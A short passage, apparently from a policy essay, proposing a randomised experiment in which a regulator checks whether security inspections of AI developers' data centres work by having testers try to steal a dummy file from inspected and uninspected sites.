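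A regulator could run a similar experiment on model weights. If developers had 40 data centres in total, it could inspect 20 at random and then have testers try to steal a dummy file from each of the 40. The testers should not know which sites had been inspected or what ratings they had received. If the testers succeeded at 12 of the uninspected sites but only five of the inspected ones, the inspections would probably be working. The regulator could also check whether the testers failed more often at sites with higher ratings.

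The experiment would make inspections look less effective than they were, because a developer that learned of a fault at one data centre would rightly correct it at the others too. The regulator could reduce this problem by running the mock thefts within days of the inspections, unless inspectors had found a route that someone could use to take a whole model. The developer should close such a route at every data centre immediately, even if doing so spoils the experiment.
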